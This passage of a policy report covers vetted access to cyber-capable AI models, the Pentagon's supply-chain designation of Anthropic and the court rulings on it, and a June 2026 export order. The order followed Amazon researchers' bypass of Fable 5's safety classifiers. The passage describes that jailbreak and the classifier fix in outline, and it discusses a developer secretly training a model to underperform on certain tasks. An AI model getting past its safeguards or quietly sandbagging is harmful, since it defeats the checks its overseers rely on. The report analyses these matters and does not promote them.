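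After approval, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and for the newer models it must also be switched on for the request. Members may not resell access or build it into products for customers. A contract with OpenAI does not guarantee admission. Applicants who think they were refused by mistake can contact OpenAI support.

### Comparison with banks

The term know-your-customer comes from banking, where the check is a legal duty. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, a US bank must verify the identity of customers who open accounts. When a company becomes a customer, the bank generally has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it, and one person who controls it. The bank must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and keep identity records for five years after an account closes. Regulators send examiners to check compliance,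 and violations can bring very large penalties. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges over its weak controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

No statute requires the identity checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, no regulator inspects them, and no agency is responsible for fining either company for a careless one. If Anthropic approved a Lisbon firm that turned out to be a front for criminals, it would be embarrassed and might lose customers. It could also be liable if the firm's owner was under sanctions.

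Without a common rule, each developer sets its own standard and can change it at any time, whereas every US bank must follow the same minimum rules. Banks also have legal protection when they share suspicions about money laundering with one another, and AI developers have no equivalent.

In the top tier of Anthropic's programme, the company reviews every application together with US officials. This provides a second opinion on the applicant, but it differs from a bank examination because nobody inspects Anthropic's own procedures.

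Legal penalties can also make companies too cautious. A bank that fears a fine may refuse whole categories of customers, such as money transfer businesses or charities that work in war zones, because examining each one is expensive and risky. A developer that faces no fine has less reason to do this, and has a commercial interest in approving people who will pay.

### Errors, costs and privacy

Neither company's guide to its programme says how many applicants the company wrongly refuses or approves, so outsiders have little evidence of how accurate the checks are. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a very large company described being refused after passing the identity check. OpenAI's system responded that either it could not verify the researcher's identity or the account was ineligible. Support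 staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. This is a single account, and a software bug may have caused the refusal, but it suggests that a refusal may reveal little about the applicant. On the risk of approving dangerous applicants, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

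The programmes also burden people outside them, because a developer that reserves a capability for vetted users has to block it for everyone else, and the blocks catch harmless work. Fable's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model, so a biologist would have been affected much more often. For members, the main burden is meeting the security requirements. A company with managed devices and a compliance department may already meet those for Red Team Access, while the Lisbon firm might have to buy equipment and change how it works.

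The privacy objection came mostly from businesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the 30-day rule overrode agreements under which Anthropic had promised to store nothing, and that customers could not opt out. A law firm or hospital that had relied on such an agreement could either accept storage or keep using older models.

Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement in September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pushback from enterprises, but the headline overstates it, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for internal work, until a new system lets them keep the monitoring data on infrastructure they control. An organisation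 with this exemption can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention. Some users with reduced safeguards may therefore leave no 30-day record, although the classifiers still check their requests as they arrive.

### Who gets left out

All 11 of Glasswing's launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and several of them, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A small competitor of CrowdStrike could lose business because it lacks a model that CrowdStrike has.

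Anthropic can reply that the alternative in April was to give Mythos Preview to nobody. For most people this is a strong answer. A clinic in Nairobi with no security team benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in software it runs, and it makes sense to start with the organisations whose code reaches the most users. The answer works less well for CrowdStrike's small competitor, which would not have fallen behind CrowdStrike if Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone.

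Anthropic also had options between limiting access to 11 launch partners and releasing the model publicly. From August, business customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because users cannot ask the model for an attack. In October the Defense tier opened Mythos models to individual researchers and open-source maintainers, six months after the first partners got access. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable while Anthropic built safeguards. But in June the company expected that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would likely need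 advanced cyber tools. If that forecast is right, slow vetting leaves small defenders exposed to attack.

Access can be harder still for foreign organisations. After the June export order, Mythos 5 returned first to a set of government-approved US organisations while international partners waited, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Defense tier should be enough for most operators of critical infrastructure in any country. But a Brazilian grid operator that wants to run the most aggressive tests on its own network needs Specialized Access, and US officials will help review its application. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large projects like Glasswing, but for now Anthropic decides who gets access, with the US government involved at the top tier.

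## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

Customers who dislike Anthropic's usage policy usually have to accept it or choose another developer. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to get Anthropic to change the policy instead. Anthropic refused to drop two of the policy's limits, and in February and March 2026 the government ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop using Claude.

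### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

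Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026) sets out the undisputed facts in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the government's response. The two limits, like Anthropic's other usage rules, were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a breach.

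The department raised no security concern about the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can buy many kinds of commercial data about Americans without a warrant, and a model could assemble the records into personal profiles far faster than human analysts.

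On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the designation implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February.

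### Whom the government barred

President Trump announced the first measure on social media on the afternoon of 27 February. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

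The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying products or services, directly or as a subcontractor, for the department's national security systems. These are information systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and command of military forces. Hegseth also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, which covers a wider range of technology purchases.

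Hegseth's post barred military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. That would include both a company that sells boots to the Army and uses Claude to answer shoppers' emails, and one that builds Claude into targeting software for the Air Force. The formal designation under the first statute would affect the software company's Air Force work but not the bootmaker. Taken literally, the post also applied to Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and provide Anthropic with computing power.

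Anthropic's government customers enforced the restrictions themselves, on their own networks. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, and applied the ban to defence contracts. Civilian agencies had already begun to comply with Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall.

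### What the two statutes allow

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a global technology industry would expose military systems to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the government exclude a supplier it considers a security risk, but they define the risk differently and require different procedures.

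| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | Any executive agency, for its own purchases |
| The risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate the technology an agency buys |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
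| Procedure | Consult procurement officials, put the findings in writing and notify Congress | Obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs, give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, put the findings in writing and notify Congress |
| If the matter is urgent | No special procedure | The agency may act first and hear the supplier afterwards |
| Effect | Exclusion from purchases for national security systems | Exclusion from the agency's covered technology purchases |

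Both statutes also let an agency bar the supplier from work that other contractors do for the agency. A supplier excluded under section 4713 can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. A contractor that had built its product on Claude and received no notice cannot file this petition.

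Neither statute lets an agency fine the supplier, bar it from selling to the public or stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The legal basis for the ban on "any commercial activity" was therefore very weak. Section 3252 also does not let the defence secretary exclude a supplier from other agencies.

Lawfare found only one earlier public use of these powers, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order applied only to contracts with the intelligence agencies. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), Anthropic was the first American company to receive a supply-chain risk designation.

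### The government's case

The government's main argument is that a supplier should not set conditions on lawful military operations. Voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and weapons, and officers answer to both, while Amodei was not elected. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on. Joel Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the government.

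Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. An officer might then have to wait during an operation for permission from an executive in San Francisco. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond these usage limits, but even a rarely used exception procedure could cause a dangerous delay.

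This argument explains why the department might choose another supplier, but to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the department also had to argue that the company might tamper with its product. Michael made that case in a four-page memo dated 2 March, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He added that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

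Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at a hearing in May. Swingle said the department had to act quickly and so had not used a less intrusive measure.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speech. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed the subject in a newspaper interview. The First Amendment protects speech on public issues, and a company keeps that protection even while negotiating a contract.

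Anthropic also disputed the technical claims. Once it gives a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot view, change or switch off that copy. To alter Claude's behaviour, it would have to train and deliver a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers would test before anyone used it. The government offered no contrary evidence. After the litigation began, the government argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect the company's moral views.

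That is a better argument, because a developer can train a model to perform badly on certain tasks, and testing might not reveal this. But any developer could do it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on trust. Openly refusing to sign a contract is weak evidence that a company plans secret sabotage, since a company with such a plan would have had more reason to sign and keep quiet.

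Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at the May hearing that if the department did not trust Claude, it could simply decide not to do business with the company. Amodei had already offered to help the department move to another supplier. However, if the department stopped buying Claude directly, contractors might still supply it inside their own products. The department could have prevented this by writing a restriction into the relevant contracts. Nothing in its record showed which less intrusive measures it had considered.

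### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked both social media directives and the section 3252 designation. The injunction order restored the situation that existed before 27 February (Lin, 2026). It did not require the department to use Claude, and the department could still lawfully switch to another supplier. The government appealed a week later but did not ask the appeals court for an emergency suspension of the order.

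On 27 August, Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still have defeated this claim by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

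Lin found that it had not proved this. The usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the government praised Claude and granted security clearances. Nobody in the department had described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth then attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and Hegseth announced the designation three days before Michael's memo.

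The government argued that its officials would not have kept negotiating if their real objection had been to Anthropic's speech. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded instead that if Michael was still close to a deal in private, the department could hardly have thought Anthropic was likely to sabotage its systems, and that the public penalties looked more like a response to public criticism. She also cited the government's interest in Anthropic's Mythos model. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

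The Supreme Court gives the government more freedom to respond to the speech of its employees and contractors than to other people's speech. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because the government had gone well beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

Lin gave several further reasons for setting the measures aside:

- The government had violated the Fifth Amendment by imposing the measures without first giving Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and had shown no urgency that justified this.
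- Anthropic did not meet the section 3252 definition of a supply-chain risk. The department's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".
- The department conceded that it had made procedural errors in the designation, and Lin found that they were not harmless.
- Hegseth had no statutory authority to forbid military contractors all commercial activity with Anthropic.

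The government defeated a separate claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, as well as claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim measures. Lin refused a seven-day suspension of the judgment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### The D.C. Circuit rulings

The D.C. Circuit considered only the section 4713 exclusion. On 8 April, in an order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused to suspend it while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. They did not finally decide whether the exclusion was lawful, but they agreed to hear the case quickly.

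The same D.C. Circuit judges ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk under the 2018 act. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

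The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to accept contract terms, not because of its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The different statutes explain part of the conflict with Lin's judgment, since Anthropic more easily fits the description of "any person" who might manipulate a product than that of "an adversary". But the retaliation claims rested on largely the same events, and the courts disagreed about what had motivated Hegseth. The California record supports Lin's reading, because Michael had expressly listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. The D.C. majority has a stronger point about the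 timing, because the government acted only after Anthropic had refused its terms, although Amodei had been speaking publicly about AI safety for years.

The technology industry has reason to worry about the September ruling even if the exclusion of Anthropic was justified. Other suppliers may hesitate to refuse a contract term if refusing can support a finding that they might manipulate their products. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the decision for widening the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

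### The restrictions still in force

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch.

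The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still pending in October. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had put it on hold until the D.C. case ended. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment too.

Unless a higher court changes either result, the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business. The bootmaker can keep using Claude for its emails, and civilian agencies no longer have to follow Trump's directive, though they may still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons.

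### Buying power without regulatory power

The government used its position as a customer to restrict access to Claude, without needing a law regulating AI. Many companies depend on government business. A contractor that earns most of its income from the Pentagon will probably give up one AI model rather than lose its contracts, even if it thinks the order is unlawful.

The measures also affected companies that the statutes did not cover. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it about them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made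 these estimates as a litigant, but the government did not dispute that contractors had begun to reconsider their use of Claude before Lin intervened.

Purchasing is a limited way to restrict access. It gives the government little influence over a company that sells nothing to it, directly or through others. Officials also could not have used either procurement statute to stop Anthropic from serving a bank in Frankfurt, even if they had thought Claude was too dangerous for it. The June export order did reach foreign users, and some people suspected it was also meant to punish Anthropic.

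## The June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 affected everyone who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed it in a letter to Anthropic, loosened it in a second letter on 26 June and withdrew it in a third on 30 June.

### From Amazon's tests to the letter

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which lacks Fable's cyber safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release. If so, officials reversed that decision within days.

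Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the call was about something else. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was instead answering a request for feedback (*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Cai and Haslett, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

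On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met to discuss what to do. Officials then urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in three calls to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei replied that the bypass was specific and left the rest of Fable's safeguards in place, but the officials were not persuaded. One told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

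Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times carried its report, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It was an "is-informed" letter, so it took effect immediately. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

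Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models. The regulation he was using required him to name the risk, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Reuters' account is therefore consistent with Bloomberg's report that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

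### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, but the letter also covered every destination outside the United States. The Commerce Department considers the use of a hosted model an export, though lawyers dispute this. On the department's view, Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve an American tourist in Paris or a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Chicago, but not to serve the programmer's German colleague with a green card.

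Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses that evening. This would have stopped most tourists in Paris but not a Canadian programmer in Chicago, whose connection looks like any other in the city. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Many people also use Claude inside another company's product, and Anthropic may know which company it is but not who is typing.

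Checking passports alone would have taken far longer than an evening and still produced errors. A German passport does not show whether its holder has a green card, so the check would have excluded some people whom the order allowed. It would also have missed foreigners who used an American's account.

The number of users makes even a very good check inadequate. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 50 million are foreign persons, and a check catches 99.9% of the foreign persons. It misses the other 0.1%:

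50,000,000 × 0.001 = 50,000

The check would therefore still admit 50,000 foreign persons, and the order allowed none. To reduce the expected number to one, it would have to catch 99.999998% of all foreign persons trying to use the model. It would also reject some Americans by mistake. At an error rate of 1%, 500,000 of the other 50 million users would lose access to a model they were entitled to use.

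Anthropic therefore had little choice on the evening of 12 June, but it may not have had to keep every American out for the next two weeks. It might have reopened Mythos 5 to a few American organisations that promised to admit only citizens and permanent residents, though it would have risked penalties if one of them made a mistake. Reddie (2026) suggested in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. An outage that American customers noticed probably put more pressure on the government than one that affected only foreigners would have.

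### What customers, researchers and allies lost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Most had used it for no more than three days, and they kept access to every older Claude model, so the shutdown was an inconvenience for ordinary users.

Security teams lost more from the shutdown. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. They had limited time to do this before attackers learned to make full use of such models, and the shutdown left them less.

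Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders while attackers could still use other models. Stamos also told Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that he feared developers would stop building tools for defensive security research if the government might punish them for it.

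The argument about attackers is stronger for Fable than for Mythos. If other public models can do what the bypass made Fable do, withdrawing Fable barely hinders an attacker. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so an attacker who got hold of it would gain abilities that other models don't provide. The government therefore had some reason to care who the Glasswing partners were.

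The order was especially awkward for foreigners working at American companies. Even if Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 running for Americans, an employer whose security team relied mainly on the model would have had to stop team members on work visas from using it. Gloster warned that restrictions like this can "fracture teams" and push people towards less visible workarounds. Anthropic had the same problem with its own foreign researchers. Rozenshtein argued that lasting controls on who may work with model weights would make it very hard for US developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

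The order also affected allied governments. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly joined Glasswing ten days before the order, and Anthropic now needed a US licence to give it Mythos 5. European officials and other US allies were frustrated that their access depended on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). They also did not know when the restriction would end.

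### The administration's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass the barrier between Fable and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the government had then acted "reluctantly". He also argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition.

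Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Tom's Hardware also cited a Semafor report that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this suspicion in the conversations about the Fable bypass.

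Anthropic's choice of partners had already damaged its relationship with the security agencies. Herrera and Nolan described a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

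These suspicions help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A bypass of Fable's safeguards would not be a reason to take Mythos away from its users, because Anthropic had already given them the capabilities those safeguards block. Including Mythos makes more sense if officials were worried about who those users were.

### Anthropic's account and its comparison tests

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, called the order a misunderstanding. The company had seen a demonstration in which the bypass was used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

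After working through the report with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published more detailed results on 30 June. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how someone could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried to get the same results from other models:

- Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. They included Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot.
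- All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single exploit produced the same demonstration. One was Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's range of small, cheap models.

These results are good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. They do not show what someone with a different target and more time might have produced with the same technique. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

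Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, wrote that she had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and that they concerned defensive security work, not mass exploitation. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Both had signed the open letter against the order.

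The government did not publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask for the evaluations behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

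At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by other departments, which he said the law did not require, S&P Global (2026) reported.

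According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the order, which CAISI's own department issued. But strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, and CAISI's overall assessment does not establish how serious this one was.

The accounts also conflict over whether Amodei refused to fix the bypass. Anthropic fixed it within about two weeks, but could hardly have trained and tested a fix in 90 minutes. Amodei could have taken Fable offline while his staff worked on the problem. Whether he should have depends on how dangerous the bypass was, which the two sides disputed.

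Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Sacks denied that the order and the dispute were connected. Revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and the administration lifted the order in less than three weeks. The bad relationship may still have made officials less willing to wait.

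### The new classifier

To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases Fable may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not measure how well Fable resists others. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who made 300 attempts could expect about three to get through. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch repeated attempts.

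The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique reached only Fable's safety margin, the low-risk requests that the classifiers block partly so that a bypass is less likely to reach anything dangerous. If so, the new classifier mainly stops low-risk answers.

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cited, officials insisted early in the negotiations on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such guardrails, and the government eventually accepted a fix for the known bypass technique, along with promises about how Anthropic would handle the next one.

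### The second and third letters

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington for talks on the weekend after the order. The talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday 16 June, but contacts continued, and ten days later Lutnick sent the second letter.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | What Lutnick wrote about Anthropic's undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for every destination and every foreign person | The same | None; Anthropic could apply for a licence |
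| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees | Licence still required | Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" |
| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required | Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity |

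Semafor reported that the 26 June list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The list named organisations, so users' nationalities did not have to be checked. A listed bank could let its Indian engineers use Mythos 5, for example. But a French researcher at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 but still not Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. The American public had access to neither, because Anthropic still could not separate American Fable users from foreign ones.

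The third letter ended the controls after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the risks the models now presented and wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and then through cloud providers. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve any of them.

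### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letters described the commitments briefly. Axios noted that the 26 June letter did not elaborate on the "protocols and standards". In the 30 June letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cited a copy seen by Reuters. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that Anthropic would also collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

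Anthropic's own announcement that day was more specific. The company made four commitments, and said that they combined new proposals with work it was already doing:

- **Early access.** Government partners can test models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them.
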